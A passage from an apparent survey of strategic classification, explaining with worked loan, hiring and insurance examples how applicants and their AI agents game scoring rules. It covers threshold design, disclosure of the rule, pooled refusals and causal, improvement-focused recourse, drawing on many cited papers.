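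*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that unequal costs also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a weaker agent halves the cost of *U*, and only some applicants have it. They can gain 30 points of score, while the others can still gain only 15. Leaving aside people who run out of *U* to add, the right threshold would be 90 for applicants with the agent and 75 for those without. A lender that can't tell them apart has to use one threshold for both. If it chooses 80, it wrongly refuses people without the agent whose honest scores are between 60 and 65, and wrongly approves people with the agent whose honest scores are between 50 and 60. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, any sensible single rule makes only these two kinds of error. Different costs also make the rule harder to calculate. The efficient method in *Minimax Group Fairness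 in Strategic Classification* (2024) works only under extra conditions on the groups' costs.

Giving everyone the agent would equalise access, but the lender would then raise its threshold to 90. The applicant with an honest score of 60 would still pay 30, for twice as many points at half the price each. Someone with an honest score of 75, who deserves the loan and paid nothing when the threshold was 75, would now pay 15. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect when a gatekeeper subsidises the disadvantaged group's costs. In some cases the subsidy left both groups worse off and only the gatekeeper gained. This doesn't mean that access to agents should stay unequal, but free access alone could be a poor substitute for better features.

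### Rules that reward real effort

Gatekeepers prefer applicants to improve rather than game the decision rule. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a gatekeeper can get people to put their effort into improving, even though it sees only the resulting features.

Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to both. If only the test counts, the student gains more from cheating than from studying. If both marks count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. The teacher can therefore make studying the best use of time by counting both marks, even though it is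 the slower way to raise either one.

This stops working if cheating and copying become too productive. At 3 points an hour, the student needs 40 minutes of each to replace an hour of study. At 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes in total, so no rule that rewards higher marks would make anyone study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can induce a kind of effort exactly when people cannot replace it with a mix that takes less total effort and produces features at least as good. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher features can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the features can.

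Lenders should therefore favour features that honest effort improves together but that people have to fake one at a time. Repaying debts from earnings improves both *R* and *U*, while a relative's money improves only *U*. An agent that makes *U* easy to fake weakens the incentive for honest effort, but the lender can restore that incentive by giving *R* more weight, as long as nobody can fake *R*. Real applicants may care only about passing and may not fully understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to such applicants.

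The lender also has to know which features make people repay and which merely accompany repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule produces as

*I*(*f*) = E[ target after people respond to *f* ] − E[ target before ]

A decision rule encourages improvement if responding to it makes applicants better at what the rule is meant to select for, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, a software company might favour job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, or better engineers might contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions would produce better engineers only in the first.

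Miller and colleagues prove that finding a decision rule that encourages improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule or report that none exists. Given two causally linked variables, one could treat the first as the target and let people change only the second. The procedure would find a rule if the second variable affects the first, and report that none exists if the influence runs the other way. Repeating this for each linked pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which observational data generally can't do. A lender that wants to encourage improvement therefore needs another source of causal knowledge, such as an experiment. Causal recourse, which advises people to make changes that also improve the target, requires the same knowledge.

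Using only causal features is not a complete answer, because Miller and colleagues show that even a rule based on a symptom can encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. A lender might reward unused credit because careful budgeting produces it, and some applicants might learn to budget to qualify. But if an agent makes unused credit easy to fake, applicants no longer need to learn to budget.

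### Lotteries and screening in stages

A sharp threshold makes gaming attractive because a single point can be worth the whole loan. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study rules that approve applicants with some probability instead of using a sharp threshold. In the loan example with *U* at 1, the lender could let the chance of approval rise steadily from zero at a score of 50 to certainty at 70. Nobody would buy points, because each would cost 2 and add only 5 percentage points to the chance of approval, which is worth 1.5 to the applicant.

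The lender would now make more mistakes by chance. Someone with an honest score of 65 would deserve the loan but have a one-in-four chance of being refused. Braverman and Garg judge rules by their accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove that, for a single feature and a broad class of costs, the best rule by this measure is one that nobody games.

Such a lottery is hard to keep in place. Once applicants stop gaming their scores, the lender would make better decisions with a sharp threshold at 60, but if applicants expect that switch, they will start gaming again. The law may also require the same outcome for applicants with the same features. Braverman and Garg suggest making the data noisier instead, for example by restricting the kinds of information the gatekeeper can see. They construct cases in which this improves both accuracy and fairness, and a regulator could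 enforce it more easily than a promise to hold a lottery. Unlike partly hidden rules, this approach limits the gatekeeper's information rather than the applicants'.

Agents make lotteries less useful in two ways. When it costs only 10 to raise *U* from 0 to 100, the lender can let *U* change the chance of approval by at most a third, or people will start paying to raise it. An agent can also enter many lotteries. With a 25 per cent chance at each of ten lenders that draw independently, an applicant has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. Each lender could refuse to redraw for the same person, but it can't stop the other nine from drawing.

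Another option is to spread the decision over time. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model people who move up and down a series of levels, with harder tests and larger rewards at the top. A person who passes moves up, one who fails moves down, and one whose result is too uncertain to decide stays at the same level. Gaming takes less effort than improvement but helps with only one test, whereas improvement carries over to later tests and fades gradually.

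An example much simpler than their model shows why this can favour improvement. Suppose an applicant needs 10 extra points at each of five stages. Gaming takes 1 unit of effort per point and must be repeated at every stage, for a total of 50. Improvement takes 3 units per point, but only a tenth of it fades between stages, so the applicant needs 30 units at first and 3 at each later stage, for a total of 42. Huang and colleagues show that if the thresholds rise gradually, a person who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves. Under other rules, gaming does better, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

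If an agent cuts the cost of gaming to 0.1 per point, gaming through all five stages costs only 5. Adding more stages would not help, because maintaining past improvement costs 3 per stage and gaming costs only 1. A lender that starts with small loans has a further advantage that this model leaves out, because it sees whether borrowers repay them. Repayment is evidence about the target itself, although a borrower could repay several small loans to default on a large one later.

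### How well the assumptions fit applicants with agents

According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), the literature on strategic classification was still far from applicable in real social settings. AI agents make some of that literature's assumptions less realistic and one more realistic.

The gatekeeper in the basic model knows the cost of every change an applicant could make. Hardt and colleagues tested what happens when the gatekeeper is wrong about these costs, using 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They built a classifier with one set of costs and simulated spammers who faced another. It beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were significantly wrong and the spammers gamed only a little. This is encouraging, but the errors were mostly random deviations from roughly correct costs. An AI agent could suddenly make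 one hard-to-change feature easy to change, and applicants would then concentrate on that feature. Lenders can try to measure costs in the field, but they would have to keep measuring as agents improve.

The spam test also suggests which deterrents to gaming a decision rule might last. Deleting a link from a post takes no effort, but Hardt and colleagues treated it as expensive because a spammer loses business without the link. The spammer would still lose that business with a better writing tool. Similarly, an agent can't shorten the time a borrower must leave money in a savings account.

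Penalties can also deter gaming. In the model by Barsotti and colleagues, people who fake a feature lose the benefit and incur an additional cost if the bank detects it. Suppose the lender in the loan example catches one in five people who buy *U*, refuses them and imposes a penalty worth 100. Before subtracting the cost of the points, the expected value of gaming is now four-fifths of 30 minus a fifth of 100, or 4. Even at 0.1 a point, nobody would buy more than 40 points.

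People rarely calculate a perfect best response, which gives gatekeepers some protection. Milli and colleagues suggest raising thresholds gradually, because knowledge of how to game a system takes time to spread. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. Barsotti and colleagues found in simulations that faking can also become less common if people imitate one another instead of working out their own best response. A company that runs agents could remove both protections by working out a response once and using it for every client.

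The assumption of rational applicants may suit agents better than people. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) found that advice from language models that couldn't see the decision rule raised average scores about as much as, or more than, the theoretical best response, though it spread effort more evenly across features.

The basic model also allows only one round, in which the gatekeeper commits to a rule and each person responds once. In practice, applicants retry and lenders revise their rules. The method that Hardt and colleagues propose learns from people's original features, before any gaming. Once agents are common, a lender's new files will contain the *U* that applicants bought, so to revise its rule this way, the lender will have to rely on older records or find out what some applicants' finances looked like before they prepared to apply.

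## The theory of how much of the rule to reveal

The basic model of strategic classification assumes that applicants know the lender's rule, but most lenders disclose only what the law requires them to tell applicants they reject. Applicants who don't know the rule still respond to what they think it is, and the lender can lose good customers when they guess wrong.

### Secret cut-offs and wrong guesses

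Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a lender that prepares for gaming and also hides its rule. Applicants see the features and results of some other people, perhaps friends, and infer a rule from them. If the lender uses the rule *f* and applicants respond to their guess *f̂*, the *price of opacity* is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where err is the share of applicants the lender judges wrongly. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing *f*.

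Suppose, as in the loan example, that everyone can raise their score by up to 15 points through gaming. A published cut-off of 75 then approves exactly the people who deserve the loan, those with honest scores of at least 60. Now suppose the lender hides the cut-off and applicants guess that it is 74. Those with honest scores between 59 and 74 raise them to exactly 74, and those between 74 and 75 do nothing because they think they already pass. The lender refuses both groups, so a one-point error in the guess excludes every creditworthy applicant with an honest score between 60 and 75.

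Ghalme and colleagues define the *enlargement set* as the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. They prove that everyone in this set would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. Some of them deserve to fail, so secrecy prevents some mistakes. But each person who deserves to fail is an error under the public rule, so these people's share of the population can't exceed that rule's error rate. If the whole enlargement set's share is more than twice that error rate, most of the people in it deserve to pass and the price of opacity must be positive. In the example, the public rule makes no errors, so secrecy can only do harm.

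Ghalme and colleagues also simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had a few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. The simulation measured accuracy against the platform's own credit grades, so it doesn't show how secrecy would affect defaults. The simulated applicants moved only as far as the boundary they had inferred, which makes near misses common. In the example, someone who guessed 74 but aimed for 76 to be safe would have got the loan.

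The lender's underlying problem is that it doesn't know what applicants will guess. If it knew that everyone would guess 74, it could move the cut-off there and lose almost nothing.

### Why disclosure can also hurt

Barsotti and colleagues came to a less favourable view of disclosure. They simulated 100 people who get feedback of varying accuracy about a bank's cut-off and can then raise either their real income or only the income they declare. The more accurate the feedback, the more people the bank wrongly approved. With exact feedback, people just below the cut-off declared just enough extra income to reach it. With vague feedback, some overestimated the cut-off and gave up, and others didn't declare enough.

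The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the lenders behave differently. The lender in Ghalme and colleagues' study allowed for gaming when it chose its rule, but the bank in the simulation did not change its cut-off. The table shows the difference for the loan example, with a cut-off of 60 for a lender that ignores gaming and 75 for one that allows for it. The ranges in the table are honest scores.

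| What applicants do | Cut-off 60 | Cut-off 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the cut-off | Wrongly approves 45 to 60 | No mistakes |
| Guess 5 points too low | No mistakes | Wrongly refuses 60 to 75 |
| Guess 5 points too high | Wrongly approves 50 to 60 | Wrongly refuses 60 to 65 |
| Do not respond | No mistakes | Wrongly refuses 60 to 75 |

A lender has good reason to keep its rule secret if it has ignored gaming, and to publish the rule if it has prepared for gaming. The worst combination is to raise the cut-off to allow for gaming and also keep the cut-off secret.

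The simulated bank was also bad at detecting false incomes. In the runs that varied the feedback, an applicant who overstated their income by a fifth of the scale had a 0.8 per cent chance of being caught. When Barsotti and colleagues made detection effective, exact feedback no longer increased wrong approvals. A bank in this position could invest in checking incomes instead of hiding its cut-off.

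Raising the cut-off and publishing it doesn't always work. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which even the best public rule does badly. Rescaled to scores from 0 to 100, the example has applicants spread evenly over the scale, and only those with 95 or more deserve approval. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points to get approved, so the lender would need a cut-off of 145 to offset the gaming, but the scale stops at 100. With a public cut-off of 100, everyone who starts at 50 or above reaches it, and the lender wrongly approves 45 per cent of all applicants.

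Now suppose the lender says nothing, and applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that the cut-off is 90 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 100. For a person at 80, going to 90 costs 10 and brings an expected 45, a gain of 35. Going to 100 costs 20 and brings a certain 50, a gain of 30. So they stop at 90, and the lender refuses them. A person at 97 already has an expected 45, but going to 100 costs only 3 and makes the 50 certain, so they go to 100 and pass. The dividing line is at 95, and the lender makes no mistakes.

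This depends entirely on what applicants believe. If they thought the two cut-offs were equally likely, everyone from 50 up would aim for 100, and the lender would gain nothing by staying silent.

### Revealing part of the rule

A lender can reveal part of its rule instead of all or none of it. In the model by Cohen and colleagues, the lender releases a set of possible rules that must include the real one. For instance, it might say that it ignores collateral, or that the cut-off lies in a certain range. All applicants start with the same beliefs about the rule, discard the possibilities the lender has excluded, and make whichever change has the best expected value.

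A range can make up for a cut-off that is too low. Suppose another department has fixed the cut-off in the loan example at 70. If the lender publishes it, people with honest scores from 55 up will pass. If the lender instead announces that the cut-off is between 68 and 75, and applicants consider every value in that range equally likely, each point they add within the range costs 1 and brings about 2 in expected value. Applicants with honest scores of at least 60 will therefore go all the way to 75, and the rest won't try, so the lender makes no mistakes. But a person at 60 now spends 15 where 10 would have been enough. The lender could have achieved the same result by publishing a real cut-off of 75, so the range is useful mainly to a lender that can't change its rule. The range also has to be narrower than 15 points. Otherwise, each added point brings no more than it costs, and nobody raises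 their score.

What the lender should reveal also depends on which mistakes it most wants to avoid. For a fixed cut-off that is at least as strict as it should be, Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimizes wrong refusals and that silence never leads to more wrong approvals than full disclosure. A bank therefore has some reason to stay silent if it mainly fears defaults, but should publish its rule if it mainly fears losing good customers. Partial disclosure sometimes leads to fewer wrong approvals than either. Finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard if applicants' beliefs can take any form, but easy if applicants consider a known list of cut-offs equally likely.

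A lender rarely knows what applicants believe. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that applicants are very cautious and change their features only if they would then pass every rule in the set. Its example is a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both don't need to study, but those who are good at only one must study the other to be sure of passing, and many will decide that this takes too much effort.

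Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that the best amount of ambiguity is generally between none and the maximum. If the real rule stays the same, adding rules to the set the lender announces can only increase what deserving applicants must spend to be certain of approval. But if the lender chooses the rule and the set together, more freedom to be ambiguous may reduce that amount. Their model includes a regulator that limits the set, because a lender with complete freedom could announce a rule alongside its opposite, and nobody would bother to respond.

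### Choosing what to tell each applicant

A lender can also give different advice to different people it refuses. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models a lender that prepares a limited number of counterfactual explanations and gives one to each person it refuses. People know nothing else about the rule, and they follow the advice if approval is worth the effort.

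From the explanations a person would follow, the lender chooses the one that makes them most likely to repay. Suppose a borrower owes €10,000 and could qualify for a new loan by cutting that debt to either €8,000 or €6,000. Their chance of repaying the new loan would be 80 per cent at €8,000 and 90 per cent at €6,000, so the lender mentions only the €6,000 target. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this by arguing that the larger improvement is probably better for the borrower in the long run. If the lender can also change its rule, it may refuse people it would profit from lending to, so that they improve further.

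Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, but a simple method that repeatedly adds the most profitable one is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. In tests on lending and credit-card data, this method earned the lender more than giving no explanations or recommending the easiest changes. These gains depend on the assumption that a person who changes their profile becomes as likely to repay as someone who always had the new profile. A borrower who hides €4,000 of debt with a relative would therefore count as more likely to repay, so the result supports disclosing explanations only when they lead to real changes.

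*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) also lets the lender recommend changes that won't affect the decision. Suppose approval is worth twice what it costs to pay off a debt, and there is a 30 per cent chance that paying it off would change the decision. If the lender reveals nothing, no applicant pays, because the expected benefit is only 0.6 times the cost. If the lender reveals the full rule, applicants pay in the 30 per cent of cases where doing so changes the decision.

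The lender can double that by recommending paying down debt whenever this would tip the decision, and also in three-sevenths of the other cases, which makes 60 per cent in all. Applicants know this policy, so they know that following a recommendation has an even chance of changing the decision, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. Half of those who follow it do not improve their chances of getting the loan, although they do end up with less debt.

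Harris and colleagues prove that partial disclosure can benefit a lender more than either silence or full disclosure, by a margin almost as large as the model allows. In simulations based on 9,282 customers with home-equity credit lines, this margin grew as applicants became less certain about the rule.

In *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) ask which explanations can leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Suppose a car insurer quotes €600 and gives a simplified formula that suggests a €100 driving course would save €150. If the real saving is €60, a customer who takes the course loses €40. Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified formula is safe for people whatever their costs only if it never exaggerates what they would gain from a change that lowers their price. In a simulation with 100 customers, a common type of approximation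 left 49 per cent worse off.

A specific recommendation with a promised result avoids this. If the insurer says "take the course and you will pay €540", the customer can see that the course isn't worth €100. Vo and colleagues also prove that, if people with the same features respond alike to the same explanation, such recommendations can bring about any harmless response that another kind of explanation could. The insurer therefore loses nothing by using them, as long as it keeps its promise. But the proof assumes that customers either follow the recommendation exactly or do nothing, and a customer with an agent might look for a cheaper change instead.

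### What happens when an agent pools refusals

Many of these results rely on people making mistakes, or on their not knowing what happened to others. People do make mistakes. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 people an accurate chart of how much each part of a college application counted and asked them to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. When there were two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found a best answer, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four parts of unequal weight. On average, people in the second group gave the most important part about four hours too few.

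An agent that can read the chart could work out the answer with simple arithmetic. This needn't harm the gatekeeper. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that when applicants misjudge the weights, their mistakes can help the gatekeeper if those who fall short are mostly unqualified, but hurt it if they are mostly qualified.

The loss of isolation is more serious. Volunteers in Germany have already asked the public to donate credit data to try to reconstruct the secret score of the credit agency SCHUFA. A company that runs agents would have such data without having to ask for it.

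In the example with a score from 0 to 100, one shared refusal can be enough for the agent to learn the cut-off. If the lender refuses a client with a score of 90, the agent knows that the cut-off is 100. It can then tell every other client with a score of 50 or more to aim for 100, and if all applicants use the agent, the lender's accuracy falls from 100 to 55 per cent. Announcing a set of possible rules also stops working once results show which one is in use. In the debt example, an agent that has worked out the rule will advise clients to pay only when it matters, so the share who pay falls from 60 per cent back to 30. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to several people's recommendations might be able to reconstruct the model.

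Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested a limited form of sharing explanations. With some probability, each person also received one other explanation, picked at random, and followed whichever benefited them more. The lender kept a significant advantage even when this probability was high. This is encouraging if explanations spread only between friends, but an agent could hold every explanation the lender has issued and choose the one that takes each client the least effort to follow.

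Pooling can also help a lender that has set its cut-off at 75 and kept it secret, because applicants guess the cut-off more accurately and the lender regains good customers it was losing. This is consistent with the fall from 9 to 4 points in the Prosper experiment. The guarantee that a recommendation won't leave applicants worse off still holds, since it never depended on their not knowing the rule.

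A lender that tries to keep agents guessing by changing its rule often and in secret may make more mistakes as a result. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, as an agent with a file of old refusals might. It finds that hiding the current rule can multiply the limit on the lender's mistakes, in one result by 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how much weight older rules keep. At γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. Applicants act on outdated guesses about the rule, and the lender is less able to predict what those guesses will be.

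### Which disclosure policies the theory favours

Pooling brings applicants close to full knowledge of the rule whatever the lender discloses, so a lender that expects agents should choose its rule as if everyone could see it. If the rule still works under that assumption, the theory favours publishing it. With a cut-off of 75, secrecy mainly hurts applicants who have no agent and must guess. In the Prosper experiment, secrecy led the lender to refuse roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who had few examples to learn from. Publishing the rule would give such applicants the knowledge that agents' clients already have.

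If no rule works once it is public, secrecy will protect the lender only until agents have pooled enough refusals to infer the rule. The lender then needs features that are harder to fake, or better detection. None of these models combines pooling, faking and detection, so a lender can't use them to work out how much detection would be enough.

When a lender advises individual applicants, the best-supported policy is to recommend a specific change and promise the result. The lender should be able to check that the change is real and be content for every applicant to make it, because an agent may pass the advice on to all its clients.

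Silence, ranges and selective advice make more sense when applicants are isolated, as in a grant competition that uses a new rule each year and announces all its results at once. Even then, the organiser would need a good idea of what applicants believe or how cautious they are. A wrong assumption could turn away the people the grant is for.

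## Recourse that improves the applicant as well as the score

A lender that promises approval in return for a specific change has to keep the promise even if the change does nothing for repayment. Most methods for generating recourse don't guard against this. They look for the cheapest change that would reverse the decision:

minimise cost(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = 1

Here *x* is the applicant's file, *x′* is the changed file, and *f* equals 1 for approval. The formula doesn't include the target, so the method recommends a worthless change if it is easier than a useful one.

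### Causes and symptoms of repayment

Suppose a lender scores two features, card debt and unused credit. Debt makes people more likely to default because it leaves them less money each month. Unused credit doesn't prevent defaults, but it accompanies repayment, because card companies give careful customers higher limits and careful customers tend to repay. A *causal graph* shows such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects:

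- debt → repayment
- debt → unused credit
- carefulness → repayment
- carefulness → unused credit

The lender can't observe how careful an applicant is, so unused credit helps it predict who will repay. An applicant can add €1,000 of unused credit by paying off €1,000 of debt or by asking for a higher card limit. Only paying off debt makes repayment more likely, because unused credit has no effect on repayment in this model. If asking for a higher limit takes five minutes, it is the easiest recourse.

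Methods called *causal recourse* account for how changing one feature affects others, such as how paying off debt also frees up credit, but they still aim only at approval. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates this with a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model relies so heavily on symptoms that it admits everyone without them. Suppressing symptoms takes less effort than getting vaccinated (0.1 against 0.5), so causal recourse recommends cough drops. The model's accuracy on the visitors it refused was roughly 95 per cent before they took the cough drops and only 5 per cent afterwards.

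### Advice that aims at the target

Improvement-focused causal recourse replaces the condition that the model must approve:

minimise cost(*a*) subject to P(*Y* = 1 after action *a*, given the applicant's file) ≥ *γ*

For a loan, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and *γ* is a chosen probability of repayment, such as 95 per cent. Only changes to the causes of repayment can make repayment more likely, so the method would never recommend a higher card limit.

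The calculation requires causal knowledge, and there are two versions of it. The more precise one needs an equation for each variable, showing how its causes and chance produce it. The lender can then infer something about an applicant's hidden circumstances from the file and calculate how the same person would fare after the action. The other version needs only the causal graph, and averages over people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. A hospital could use it to estimate how much vaccination helps people in a visitor's zip code, but the estimate wouldn't account for the visitor's own symptoms. Both versions assume that no hidden factor affects more than one variable. The loan example breaks this assumption, because carefulness affects both unused credit and repayment.

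People who improve also need the model to recognise it. König and colleagues prove that

P(approval) ≥ (*γ* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the predicted probability of repayment that the lender requires. If *t* is 50 per cent, advice with a 95 per cent chance of improvement has at least a 90 per cent chance of approval. For the version that needs only the graph, this holds if the lender's model predicts as well as its features allow, and if the advice doesn't produce kinds of applicant the model has never encountered. For the more precise version, the lender must also consider the old file and the action the applicant took.

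The researchers compared the methods in four simulated settings. In one, an employer wants skilled programmers. Degrees and experience cause skill, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, only indicates it. Applicants who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse added GitHub activity, and almost none of them became qualified. With *γ* at 90 per cent, 96 per cent of those who followed improvement-focused advice became qualified, but this took about 100 times as much effort as following causal recourse. The researchers chose the effort values, so the exact ratio means little, but a degree clearly takes more effort than a busier profile.

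They also tested whether other models trained on the same data would approve the same people. In the hiring simulation, these models accepted 70 per cent of those who had followed causal recourse and 96 per cent of those who had followed improvement-focused advice. But in a more detailed Covid simulation, the other models accepted almost everyone who had gamed the original model, and only 89 per cent of those who had followed improvement-focused advice. Replacing a model with a similar one may therefore do nothing to stop gaming.

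### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Retraining on new data is more likely to help, because predictions can be *performative*, meaning that they change the behaviour they are meant to predict. Once many hospital visitors have taken cough drops, a lack of symptoms is weaker evidence of health. When König and colleagues retrained the hospital's model on equal amounts of data from before and after the advice, the new model also required vaccination. The cough drops then worked only for visitors who were already vaccinated. Given the example's probabilities, these were about 13 per cent of those refused.

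*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines when advice still works after the model is retrained. The paper calls advice *performatively valid* if the retrained model still approves every profile that the old one approved, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. It proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid only if it recommends changing an effect of the target, or if the decision or the advice depends on such an effect.

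This means even advice to make a real improvement can fail. In one of their examples, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified, so an employer accepts everyone with a degree. It refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able. If they all get degrees, only 18 per cent of them become qualified. Once these new degree holders supply a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all degree holders falls to 43 per cent. The retrained model then refuses everyone with a degree, including those the employer used to accept.

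Advice to change only causes is safe from this under either of two conditions. The first is that chance influences on the target and its effects are drawn afresh before the next decision, as when a patient's mood differs from day to day. The second is that these influences stay the same, but the old and new files are equally informative about them, as happens, for instance, if every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term. A borrower's carefulness probably doesn't change between two applications, so a lender would have to rely on the second condition or stop using effects.

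In the experiments, a third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In a simulation based on real college records, retraining lowered these people's acceptance rate by about 80 percentage points if they had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. The rate didn't fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice, either in that simulation or in any of five artificial settings. But in one artificial setting, the rate for ordinary counterfactuals fell by only one percentage point, so gaming sometimes still works after retraining.

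Advice on gaming a loan model is slow to expire, because the lender has to lend money and wait for defaults before its data show that unused credit has become a poor predictor. An applicant's agent needs only one approval, and a company that runs agents can look for another easy change after each retraining.

### Choosing the score and the advice together

A lender could instead allow for the response when it designs the score. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a lender that adds up points for each feature and recommends whatever action gives the applicant the most points after subtracting its cost. They assume that the cost of a change rises with its square, and derive the best action as

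*a*\* = (*κ*/2) *C*⁻¹ *Gw*

The list *w* contains the points per unit of each feature. *G* adds the knock-on effects of each action along the arrows of the graph, *C* contains the costs, and *κ* measures how easily applicants can change anything. If the cost of each action doesn't depend on the others, applicants do more of an action when it earns more points in total and less when it costs more.

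In the loan example, suppose applicants earn one point for each €1,000 of debt they pay off and one for each €1,000 of unused credit. Paying off €1,000 earns two points, because it also frees up credit, while raising the credit limit by €1,000 earns one. With *κ* = 1 and cost factors of 1 for paying off debt and 0.5 for raising the limit, applicants pay off €1,000 and raise their limit by €1,000, which earns three points. If an agent cuts the cost factor for raising the limit to 0.05, applicants still pay off €1,000 but raise their limit by €10,000. They now gain 12 points but are no more likely to repay than they were without the agent's help.

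The lender wants points that predict repayment accurately after people have responded to them. Avasarala and colleagues search for them by repeated retraining. The lender announces a score, applicants respond, and the lender fits a new score to the new data. A score is *stable* if retraining returns the same score. They test a version that refits the score completely in every round and one that adjusts it in small steps. A stable score isn't necessarily the best one, but they prove that it is close to the best if applicants respond weakly enough.

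They tested this on two datasets. The loan data are semi-synthetic, with seven features generated by equations: gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings. For example, each extra unit of income adds 1.5 units of savings. The other dataset contains records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and they condensed its 23 variables into six. They replaced the recorded defaults with probabilities from a statistical model, and used regression to estimate the strength of each arrow in a graph they had assumed. The responses are simulated too, so the study can't show whether following the advice would have prevented any defaults.

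On the Taiwan data, complete refitting settled within a few rounds at every value of *κ* tested. On the loan data, it settled quickly at small values but didn't settle at 5, 10 or 15. Small steps made slower but steady progress on both datasets, although some runs didn't reach the required precision. As applicants responded more strongly, the prediction errors of a score that ignored their response grew relative to those of the stable score. These results don't measure how much of the response was gaming.

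The proof guarantees convergence only if *κ* is below about 10⁻⁸. At that value, applicants in the loan example would pay off a thousandth of a cent, so the guarantee applies only when applicants barely respond. The Taiwan simulations converged with *κ* more than a hundred million times larger. The proof's limit is so low because it relies on a worst-case estimate of how sharply the errors can change. A lender therefore can't count on the guarantee and would have to test on its own data whether retraining converges.

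The response formula also gives every applicant the same change, whatever their starting point. A lender could cancel the change by subtracting a fixed number of points from everyone. Real gaming is harder to correct because some applicants have a capable agent and others don't.

### An agent that ignores the advice

Applicants don't have to follow improvement-focused advice, even though the lender is committed to honoring it. In the hiring simulation, an agent told to "get a degree" can still look for the change that takes a hundredth of the effort, and it may find one easily. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, first proposed restricting the advice instead of changing the model. Their example is a car insurer that charges minivan owners less because defensive drivers tend to buy minivans. The insurer would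 keep using this feature but never recommend buying a minivan. They also want people who contest a decision to get a full explanation of the model on request, which could reveal the minivan discount to an agent. The insurer would guarantee results only for changes that reduce risk, but the agent doesn't need a guarantee if the current model already gives the discount.

The approach of Avasarala and colleagues works better when applicants don't follow recommendations, because it recommends the action that a self-interested applicant would choose anyway. The score itself protects the lender. But to calculate that score, the lender has to know how hard each change is for the applicant, and a new agent can make one of those changes much easier, as with the card limit.

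The lender also has to know the causal graph, and different graphs can fit the same data equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. Whichever the lender assumes, the successful action that takes the least effort would fail if the other were true. Changing both savings and debt works in either case but takes slightly more effort.

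Such a compromise isn't always available. In simulations with 20 features in a chain, Li and colleagues looked for actions that would work under all 20 possible graphs. They found one for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of these actions reversed the decision. When they required success under only 80 per cent of the graphs, they could advise 436 people, but only 184 of the actions worked. In a semi-synthetic loan test with four possible graphs, they found advice for 94 per cent of applicants if people could change their savings directly, and for 20 per cent if they couldn't. That 20 per cent fell to 2 per cent with eight possible graphs.

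These tests measured only whether the decision changed. To give advice that also improves repayment, the lender has to know what causes repayment, which is even harder. An agent that games the score only has to know which recorded figures earn points and how to change them.

### Scores that use only causes

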